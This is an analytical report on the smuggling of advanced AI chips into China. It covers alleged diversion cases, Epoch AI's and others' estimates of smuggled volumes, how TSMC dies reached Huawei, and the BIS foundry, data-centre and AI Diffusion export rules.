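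The customer check seems to have worked at first. According to Inquisitr's summary of the indictment, the server maker put a compliance hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025. Sun allegedly told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. At eight chips per server, that would be more than 8,000 chips. A hold on a named customer has little effect if someone at the seller is willing to supply that customer under another name.

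Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites was more useful than the Supermicro audit because it revealed a shortfall to investigate, but it couldn't show where the missing machines went. The new indictment doesn't settle where they went either, because it concerns servers from one manufacturer and Megaspeed had other suppliers.

A check on Megaspeed's ownership might have stopped the sales altogether. If its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China, every sale of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed would have needed a licence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the Washington investigative group C4ADS, describes a web of owners who "may have ties" to China. That is far from establishing where the parent is headquartered, but it suggests why sellers found this hard to determine.

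### Smaller cases and the routes into China

Epoch AI lists the alleged diversions of 2024 and 2025 for which it could find quantities. It leaves out attempts known to have failed.

| Alleged diversion | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
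| "Mike" | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| "William" | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Leslie Zhou | about 2,000 | about 2,000 |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Three cases of 400 chips or fewer | 466 | about 147 |
| Total, as Epoch AI gives it | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

The evidence varies a great deal from row to row. Epoch AI cites a plea deal for the belief that the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global row reached China. "William" is the name a broker used with journalists. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a $390 million case in Singapore. The Aperia and Li Ming rows, at $250 million and $140 million, add up to that amount, so they probably represent that case. Singapore arrested three people on suspicion of diverting the servers and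 charged them with fraud.

William's order is another example of a site visit that did not prevent a sale. The order was worth $120 million, large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff, but they came to check that the equipment was properly installed, which gave them little reason to ask who owned the building.

Profit explains much of the smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that black-market prices can reach one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. In the Leslie Zhou case, servers that would normally cost about $50 million sold for $103 million. Chinese law does not forbid reselling these chips, so dealers in Shenzhen can advertise openly. CNAS found that most of the Chinese sellers journalists interviewed worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and shipped under false descriptions.

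Kondi used public records and found much smaller quantities. Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts and came through companies without the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. Kondi also traced 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China from 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or about half of one per cent of the value of Company-1's alleged purchases.

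These figures include only chips that someone named in a document, so Kondi is surely right that they understate the trade. They are still valuable because they don't depend on prosecutors or anonymous brokers. The university purchases also provide evidence of who uses the chips, and the large cases mostly lack such evidence.

### Jensen Huang's change of position

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed reports that the company's best chips were reaching China. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes him as saying, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." Huang pointed out that one of Nvidia's latest systems weighed nearly two tonnes, too much to carry in a backpack, and said that buyers monitored themselves carefully. But smugglers can ship heavy servers by freight, and according to prosecutors, the last of the $510 million in Supermicro servers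 were on their way to China that same month.

Huang later declined Senator Elizabeth Warren's invitation to testify about sales to China and offered lawmakers a tour of Nvidia's headquarters, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang won’t testify before the Senate on Nvidia’s China chip sales*. But he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. The chairman, Tim Scott, opened by asking whether American companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He also described the supply chain as "complicated and vast", with leaks along the way.

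Huang concedes less in the written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He said he believed Nvidia had never knowingly supplied restricted chips to a buyer who was sending them on to China or planned to. He also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating. These statements are about belief, which is narrower than knowledge as BIS defines it, so they could be accurate and still leave open whether Nvidia asked enough questions.

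Nvidia's accounts suggest that it needed to know little about where its chips went. In fiscal 2025 it billed 18 per cent of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but shipments there accounted for less than 2 per cent, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*. Customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is lawful and common but made an invoice a poor guide to a chip's location.

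Huang told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling". By then Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice-president of global intelligence, and its board had set up a committee on national security and exports. The company had also deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

The government has had few resources for its side of such a partnership. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while BIS's annual budget for export enforcement was about $55 million. It recommended more money, rewards for whistleblowers and a duty to notify BIS whenever a controlled chip is exported, reexported or changes owner. It also wanted owners outside the United States to prove periodically that their chips were not in China. The notification duty would have created a record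 of who owned the chips that did not depend on Supermicro's sales staff, though every lawful buyer would also have to do the paperwork.

### How Epoch AI estimates the total

No one knows how many chips smugglers have moved into China. Epoch AI makes one estimate from known diversions and another from the resale market, then combines them. In principle, both should give about the same answer, because a smuggler has to get a chip out of the legitimate supply chain and then pass it to a user.

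For the first estimate, Epoch AI starts with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the table. It reduces that figure because some allegations may be false or overstated and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion of the Supermicro servers went to China and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then applies a general discount for accuracy, with a central value of 80 per cent. Finally it divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect, with a central value of about 25 per cent. In simplified form:

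total smuggled = alleged diversions × share that really reached China ÷ share detected

Epoch AI has no exact value for any of these inputs, so it uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation many times with a random value for each input from a plausible range. The spread of results shows how uncertain the total is. The median is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

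The share detected has by far the largest effect. A rough calculation with fixed values shows why. Take three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the smaller cases, which comes to about 191,000 H100-equivalents. The 80 per cent accuracy discount reduces this to about 153,000. The total then depends on how much smuggling goes unseen:

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100-equivalents) |
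|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |
| 25 per cent | 612,000 |
| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 80 per cent | 191,000 |

The same evidence is therefore compatible with totals that differ by a factor of eight. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent for the detection rate, but a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. This discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimated total, which is roughly 191,000 using the first range and 255,000 using the second.

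The central value of 25 per cent comes partly from detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud, and argues that chip smuggling resembles these more than it resembles drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also reveals earlier deals. That is reasonable, and the Supermicro case supports it, since a single indictment covered two years of sales. But the analogy is loose, because tax authorities can estimate how much evasion they miss by auditing a random sample of taxpayers, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI chips.

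The starting count is also uncertain, because Supermicro and Megaspeed make up almost 90 per cent of it and their figures may overlap. Epoch AI noted when it published the estimate in April 2026 that Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies with different suppliers. Some overlap has seemed more likely since the December indictment, because prosecutors now say that the Supermicro defendants were also buying for Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were already in the Supermicro figure, the count would fall to about 171,000. That is an extreme assumption, but even a partial overlap would lower the estimate.

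In the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors in China by the number of chips each sells in a year. It assumes there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. The 2025 range is wider because journalists reported less on the market that year. Epoch AI assumes each vendor sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger vendors from April to July 2025, because the United States had just restricted the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip made for China, and buyers were looking for alternatives. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in those months.

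Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without a vendor, so Epoch AI assumes that vendors handle about 82 per cent of the trade and scales up their sales to estimate the total. If 75 vendors sold 1,500 chips each, for example, their sales would come to 112,500 chips, and the estimated total would be about 137,000. Epoch AI then converts the total into H100-equivalents according to the mix of chip models. This second simulation gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

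Epoch AI combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average of their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the resale figure, despite that figure's lower weight, because both sets of results include a few very high values, and a high value from either set raises the average. For example, if one simulation gives 300,000 and the other 1.5 million, their simple average is 900,000, well above either median.

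Epoch AI also writes that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000, but its own figures support a slightly weaker claim. The combined interval implies about a 5 per cent chance that the total is below 290,000, and the diversion estimate alone implies a higher chance. The evidence that a large amount of smuggling has occurred is much stronger than the evidence for any particular minimum.

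### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

Two earlier estimates gave lower medians. CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024 by modelling two routes. In the first, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers. In the second, cloud companies acting as fronts buy in bulk from server makers and send part of their stock to China. CNAS published its estimate in June 2025, nine months before the Supermicro indictment, and the second route closely resembles the current allegations about Megaspeed.

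The other estimate comes from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The article uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and runs a similar simulation for 2025.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | about 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (193,500 to 1,345,000) |
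| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1,289,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1,593,000) |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and all figures except CNAS's are in H100-equivalents. This difference in units explains some of the gap between the estimates. CNAS assumed that about a third of the smuggled chips were A100s, an older and much slower model, so Epoch AI converts CNAS's 140,000 chips into about 103,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of these chips as a full H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or the similar B300s, which raises its total considerably. The three estimates are closer in numbers of chips.

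All three intervals overlap, but this is weaker confirmation than it appears because the estimates share sources. ChinaTalk reused the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took its vendor numbers for 2024 and most of its sales range from CNAS. All three also depend heavily on the same few newspaper investigations, so an error in one of these could affect every estimate. A single case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose by 30 per cent, from 240,000, after the Supermicro charges became public.

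CNAS made one largely independent check of its estimate. Its researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips. The sellers' claimed quantities implied a total stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable, and dealers have reason to exaggerate, but the figure is of the same order of magnitude as CNAS's estimate.

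How much smuggled chips matter to China depends on the total they are compared with. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips equals about a third of China's computing power. ChinaTalk's estimate equals about a quarter of the computing power inside China, but only 16 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents it thinks China can use. That larger total includes about a million H100-equivalents rented abroad, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate for smuggling. None of the three smuggling estimates includes rented computing power, much of which was lawful at the time.

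These estimates also do not measure how much useful work the smuggled chips do. Nvidia does not service the chips, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how many are running in the large clusters needed to train a frontier model. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that have burned out. Prosecutors and Kondi have identified some buyers with military ties, but no one has estimated what share of the chips such buyers hold.

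The three estimates also cover only chips, mostly Nvidia's, that left the supply chain after a sale. They leave out the processors that Huawei allegedly obtained from TSMC.

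## Chips made in Taiwan that reached Huawei, and the checks on foundries

Diversion can begin before a chip is made. Most companies that design advanced chips own no factories, so they send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC. The foundry prints many copies of a design, called dies, on a silicon disc called a wafer. The foundry or a separate packaging company then seals one or more dies, often with high-bandwidth memory, into a finished chip.

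A dishonest designer can deceive a foundry by understating a chip's performance or by ordering another company's chip as its own. A server maker like Supermicro can look up the published speed of an H100, but a foundry usually gets its only description of a new design from the customer.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

Huawei has been under a strict US export ban since 2020. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die that TSMC had made. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese design company. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo and informed the American and Taiwanese governments, according to Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?*.

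TechSpot reported that two unnamed people told Reuters Huawei had given its designs to Sophgo, which passed them to TSMC. Sophgo denied any links to Huawei, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*. The matching dies are strong evidence that Sophgo's order supplied Huawei, but they don't show how the dies reached Huawei or who at Sophgo knew. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025 over the affair, Verdict reported.

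Estimates of how many dies reached Huawei range from about two million to nearly three million. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip* gives the higher figure, citing Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up* implies the lower one, reporting enough silicon for around a million processors with two dies each. The House Select Committee on China (2026), in a letter to BIS, valued the wafers at roughly $500 million, which works out at about $170 to $250 a die. That total is a fifth of what Company-1 paid for Supermicro's servers, but Huawei was getting bare silicon at a manufacturer's price.

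Huawei seems to have stockpiled TSMC dies that it could still use after TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. A year after that cutoff, TechInsights found TSMC dies in multiple samples of the newer Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025).

Reuters reported in April 2025, in an article carried by the South China Morning Post, that TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. The regulations allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million in transactions could bring a $1 billion fine. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China still described the penalty as potential. It also wrote that TSMC had cut ties with other companies over similar concerns.

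### Why the earlier warning signs failed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had foreseen this kind of deception when it published its 2023 red flag about chips with more than 50 billion transistors. In January 2025 it gave several reasons why the red flag had not been enough. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits, and foundries had no guidance about them. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and hire another company to package it into something more powerful. Even a foundry that did its own packaging might have signed a contract that kept it from studying the design file, and it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the file anyway.

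BIS therefore looked for facts that did not depend on the customer's honesty. It chose the manufacturing process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors in the finished chip, which the foundry and the packaging company can work out together.

### How the January 2025 rule works

Since 31 January 2025, the foundry due diligence rule has applied to foundries and packaging companies that export advanced logic chips, which process data rather than store it. A chip counts as advanced if the foundry makes it with a "16/14 nanometre" or newer process, or with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processors. The exporter must presume that any such chip falls under 3A090.a and is for data centres. Until someone rebuts that presumption, a foundry must follow the same licensing rules for a phone processor made this way as for an advanced AI chip.

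There are three ways to rebut it, depending on who vouches for the chip:

| Who vouches | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The designer | BIS has approved the designer, or the designer qualifies as "authorised" |
| The foundry | It packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the transistor count is below the limit |
| A packaging company | BIS has approved the company, and it attests that the transistor count is below the limit |

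BIS began with a list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing, Sony and Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS and other agencies had considered factors such as each company's ownership, its record on export controls and its history of buying advanced chips. A foundry can rely on an approved designer's own figures for TPP and performance density.

Authorised status is for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, mostly American allies and other close partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country. The designer must also give the foundry information about itself, which the foundry sends to BIS every quarter with a list of the products and quantities sold. This information includes answers to a questionnaire, with questions such as whether a freight company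 is the final destination or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. If the answer is yes, the foundry must investigate before going ahead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) placed the reporting duty on foundries because few foundries can make these chips, while many companies design them. BIS intended authorised designer status to be temporary. Designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer can keep the status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days.

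The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. For each die, the calculation is:

approximate transistor count = transistor density of the process × area of the die

The exporter then adds up the transistor counts of the dies in the package. The density is the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so a sparse die gets the same count as a full one of the same area. This method is crude, but the foundry can use it without opening the design file.

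The transistor limit is less reliable as a test of performance. A chip below it could still exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800, although the Bureau of Industry and Security considered it "very unlikely" that such a chip would be an advanced AI chip. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors and a TPP of about 15,830, so a chip with 25 billion transistors and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 4,950. That chip would still need a licence wherever the rules require one for advanced AI chips, because an attestation removes only the presumption. But in practice, the foundry would again be relying on the customer to disclose how powerful the chip was.

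The rule would probably still have stopped Sophgo's orders, even if nobody had discovered Huawei's part in them. A Chinese company could not be an approved or authorised designer. The House Select Committee on China describes the exports as unpackaged dies, so no foundry or approved packaging company could have attested to a final transistor count. TSMC would therefore have needed a licence to supply Sophgo, and BIS would very likely have refused it.

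### An honest designer with 25 billion transistors

Suppose a company in Penang, Malaysia, designs a chip to process video from security cameras. TSMC makes it with a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre. The die measures 250 square millimetres, so it holds 25 billion transistors. The chip's TPP is 300, far below every threshold, but the process is newer than 16 nanometres, so TSMC must initially presume that it is an AI chip for data centres.

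The company is not on the approved list, and it can't be authorised because Malaysia is in neither Country Group A:1 nor A:5. Until November 2026 this mattered little. If TSMC packaged the chip in Taiwan, it could calculate the transistor count, attest that 25 billion was below the 30 billion limit and ship the chip as an ordinary one. The designer could also use one of 24 approved packaging companies, including KESM Industries in Malaysia.

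The main drawback was that the designer had fewer suppliers to choose from. The presumption would still apply if the designer chose a cheaper packaging company that was not on the list. It would also apply if the designer put two of the dies in one package, because the package would then have 50 billion transistors, even though the two chips' combined TPP would be only 600.

### The change in November 2026

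For more than a year, foundries could not be certain how much of the rule was in force, because it relied on the worldwide licence requirement that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. BIS guidance from May 2026 settled the question for openly Chinese designers but not for those that claimed to have no Chinese parent (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

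John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, urged BIS in August 2026 to confirm that the foundry rule still applied. He warned that there could be another failure like the Sophgo case if foundries decided it did not. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and others had continued to follow the rule. BIS rescinded the unenforced requirement in November but kept the presumption about advanced logic chips, with fewer ways to rebut it.

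The Korean journalist 이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that attestations by foundries and packaging companies no longer count if the designer or its ultimate parent is located in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country. The same applies to Malaysia and the four other countries that the rule added to the licence list. These designers can now rebut the presumption only through their own approved or authorised status.

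TSMC can therefore no longer clear the Penang company's camera chip by counting transistors. Either BIS must approve the company as a designer, or TSMC must get a licence to send it a chip with a TPP of 300. For a competitor in Japan with an identical chip and no parent in the listed countries, TSMC can still attest to the transistor count, even if the competitor never applies for approval and loses its authorised status.

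The amendment hurts Chinese chip designers most. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC could itself rebut the presumption for a Chinese company's chip if TSMC made and packaged the chip and it had fewer than 30 billion transistors. TSMC can no longer do this, and BIS does not accept applications for approved status from companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The amendment therefore affects Chinese designers of ordinary advanced chips, such as phone processors, as well as companies trying to obtain AI chips.

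### Reasons and objections

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the change gives the US government "critical oversight" of companies in certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. According to 이, the change aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up a disguised company in Southeast Asia, dividing a design into chips below the transistor limit and ordering them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The comparison with the H100 suggests that such a scheme could work. Applying for approval also requires a company to disclose its ownership to officials, which a transistor count doesn't reveal.

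For an honest company, the difficulty is getting that approval. A committee from several agencies reviews the application and may want to inspect the site first. The factors listed in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule include the applicant's export record, its history of buying advanced chips, and its home country's export controls. A start-up has little history and cannot change its country's export controls. The rule is also unclear about who should apply. One passage describes applicants as designers planning to make 3A090.a chips, which the Penang company is not, while another requires only that they have designed chips or have credible plans to do so.

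Approval may take a while. In April 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the deadline, partly to give itself more time to process applications. It expected the extension to produce 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers, but it made that estimate before the November rule gave companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil a new reason to apply.

The 2025 rule had partly answered the industry's requests for clearer guidance on checking chips. Its transistor limit let a small designer check before ordering whether a chip would qualify. 이 reports that the designers using this route were mainly small and medium-sized companies without approved status, and that the change has caused concern about the effects on Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung. These six can lose business even though BIS still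 trusts their attestations for designers in other countries.

Morrison Foerster expects the November rule to have "major implications for a broad set of industries" and notes that some of the changes were unexpected. The rule took effect on publication, 19 November, but companies can comment until 19 January 2027. They could ask whether BIS could keep the transistor test for designers whose owners it can verify, without requiring full approval. That would preserve the check on ownership at a lower cost to companies whose chips are far below the AI thresholds.

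The change comes as designers in the region are moving to more advanced processes. In October 2026 several Malaysian chip designers and Singapore's Quest Global joined a partnership around Rapidus, a Japanese foundry developing a 2-nanometre process, according to *Malaysian chip designers eye new business through Japanese foundry Rapidus* (Tan, 2026). Every logic chip made with that process falls under the presumption, however modest its performance. Previously, Rapidus could have packaged a small chip in Japan and vouched for it. Now, if a Malaysian company designs the chip, Rapidus will have to either wait for BIS to approve the designer or apply for a licence, which gives it a reason to prefer a customer in Japan.

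## Trusted data centres and country tiers, 2024 to 2025

Once BIS has approved a chip designer, foundries can rely on that approval for every later order. BIS tried something similar for buyers of finished chips. In October 2024 it invited data centres to apply for validated end user status. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted every country into one of three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

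### The data centre programme of October 2024

The validated end user programme already covered companies in China and India, most of them in the chip industry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centres in any country outside Country Group D:5 where advanced AI chips needed a licence, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

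An applicant had to describe its owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any dealings with governments, armed forces or companies on US blacklists. It also had to list its current and potential customers unless the law forbade this or the circumstances were exceptional. A cloud company from outside the US therefore had to tell the US government whom it hoped to sell to.

For each site, the applicant described its physical security, its rules on staff access and its plans for cyber security, logging and responding to incidents. It also had to state how much computing power each intended use required, which is a useful check against diversion. Company-1 in the Supermicro case, which allegedly had nowhere to use most of its servers, would have struggled to explain its figures.

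The supply chain requirement at first meant that applicants had to plan to keep all equipment of Chinese origin out of the data centre. Read literally, that covered cables and air conditioning as well as servers. In January 2025, BIS narrowed the requirement to advanced chips, advanced networking equipment and items that American telecoms regulators had already listed as security risks.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application. If they approved it, BIS sent a letter listing the permitted goods and the conditions. BIS could tailor the conditions to the risk, for example by capping the computing power the data centre could supply to restricted customers. The data centre could move chips between its own approved sites but needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else.

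Every six months, the data centre had to send BIS an inventory of its chips, with the dates they arrived and who received them. It also had to list its customers and what each used the computing power for. Foreign companies that sent chips on to the data centre filed their own reports, so BIS could compare the two. A similar comparison revealed the gap at Megaspeed. Since the data centre wrote its own inventory, BIS also required it to accept on-site reviews by American officials.

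The applicant's government also had to assure the Commerce and State departments that the technology would be safe and secure. A well-run company could therefore fail to qualify because its government was unwilling to negotiate.

BIS expected ten applications to the programme, but it is unclear whether BIS approved any. Its published list of validated end users contained no data centres when the programme began, and BIS rewrote the programme 15 weeks later.

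### Three groups of countries

Earlier controls were meant to keep even small numbers of advanced AI chips away from China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, also addressed large clusters in other countries, because BIS reasoned that they could train frontier models, which someone might then steal or misuse. BIS required a licence to send the most powerful chips (3A090.a and 4A090.a) anywhere in the world, with exceptions for sales it considered low-risk.

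| Group | Members | Treatment of chip sales |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | In Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Elsewhere: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan | No licence for companies based in the group, if they sign a certificate |
| Middle group | All countries in neither of the other groups | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial |
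| Barred group | Country Group D:5, including China, and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* puts the number of capped countries at about 120.

BIS chose the allies by two tests. The government had to have measures against diversion, and the country needed an "ecosystem" of firms likely to use advanced AI in ways that served interests it shared with the United States. The second test is more of a political judgement than a measurable standard. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Poland, Portugal and Greece were in the middle group, as were Switzerland, Israel, Singapore and India. (Poland had also been in the second tier of the 1996 computer rules.)

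A company in the group of allied countries had to certify that it would not pass the chips to companies from outside the group, or rent such companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. Its ultimate parent also had to be based in the group. Poland was outside the group, so a Polish company's data centre in Berlin did not qualify.

The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who obtains them can run the model without repeating the training, so controlling chips alone would not protect a finished model. BIS required a licence to export the weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations, with an exception for allied-country companies that met security standards. The requirement did not apply to models whose developers had published the weights.

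### Country caps and small orders

BIS set the cap for each middle-group country at 790 million TPP of installed chips for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,830, so the calculation is:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,830 ≈ 49,900 H100s

India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same cap as Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000. A uniform cap fitted the aim of preventing large clusters, but it did not reflect how many chips each country could put to use. BIS could raise a country's cap to up to double, about 99,800 H100s, if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips. Chips that broke down, or that their owners sold or moved elsewhere, no longer counted towards the cap.

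Small orders needed no licence. Each buyer outside the barred group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after certifying that it was within the limit. BIS planned to track the national cap by adding up the chips it had licensed, which would leave out these small orders.

Smugglers could have exploited this exception. Ten shell companies, each with a convincing certificate, could have bought about 17,000 H100s a year without a licence. BIS tried to reduce the risk by requiring the seller to ship directly to the final owner rather than through a distributor. The seller also had to send BIS the buyer's certificate within 30 days of the shipment, so officials might have noticed a cluster of new companies, but only after the chips had left.

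### Universal and national validated end users

For companies that wanted more, BIS divided the data centre programme in two. A company based in the United States or an allied country could become a universal validated end user, and one approval would cover its data centres anywhere outside the barred group. A company from a middle-group country could become a national validated end user, but would need a separate approval for each country where it operated. BIS said it would decide on complete applications for universal status within 30 days, "as appropriate".

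A universal validated end user had to limit how it spread its computing power around the world:

| Location | Largest share of the company's total |
|---|---|
| All middle-group countries together | 25 per cent |
| Any one middle-group country | 7 per cent |
| Outside the United States, for American companies | 50 per cent |

An American cloud company with chips equal to a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in middle-group countries, with no more than 70,000 (7 per cent) in any one of them. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the 7 per cent allowance would likely amount to hundreds of thousands of chips. A company would need nearly 2.9 million chips in total for that allowance to reach 200,000.

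For national validated end users, BIS set a limit for each company in each country, which rose over time:

| Period | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

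BIS intended these limits to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models. It did not count these companies' chips towards the national cap, and several companies could hold validated status in one country. By 2027, a single validated company could therefore have more than six times as much computing power as the cap allowed all ordinary licence holders in the country combined. BIS said it set the national caps partly to encourage companies to seek validated status.

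### The security standards

Both kinds of validated end user had to meet standards based on FedRAMP High, the US government's requirements for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm every year that they met the standards. The main server areas could not have windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intruder detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone, presumably including the host government, from seizing the chips.

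Some requirements dealt directly with diversion. The company had to document the chain of custody for shipments, count the chips on arrival and report any loss within 30 days. Applicants for national status also had to explain how they could show that chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

Companies could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services. People who had worked for Chinese companies needed extra vetting. Owners had to disclose Chinese investment in the business, except for very small stakes in companies listed mainly on allied stock exchanges.

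Companies had until 15 January 2026 to meet the main requirements on site security, cyber security and staff vetting. This gave them time to build, but a newly approved company could therefore have received chips in 2025 before meeting the standards that justified its approval.

### A Polish company that wants 75,000 H100s

Suppose a Polish cloud company had wanted 75,000 H100s by the end of 2025. These would have totalled about 1,187 million TPP, about 1.5 times Poland's cap. If other Polish buyers already had licences for 20,000 H100s, the cap would have left room for only about 29,900 more. The small-order exception would have allowed the company 1,700 chips a year, so buying all 75,000 that way would have taken about 44 years.

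The Polish government could have offered assurances and asked for a higher cap. If BIS had doubled the cap, about 79,800 H100s would have been available after the existing orders. The company could then have bought its 75,000, leaving fewer than 5,000 for all other licence applicants in Poland until the end of 2027.

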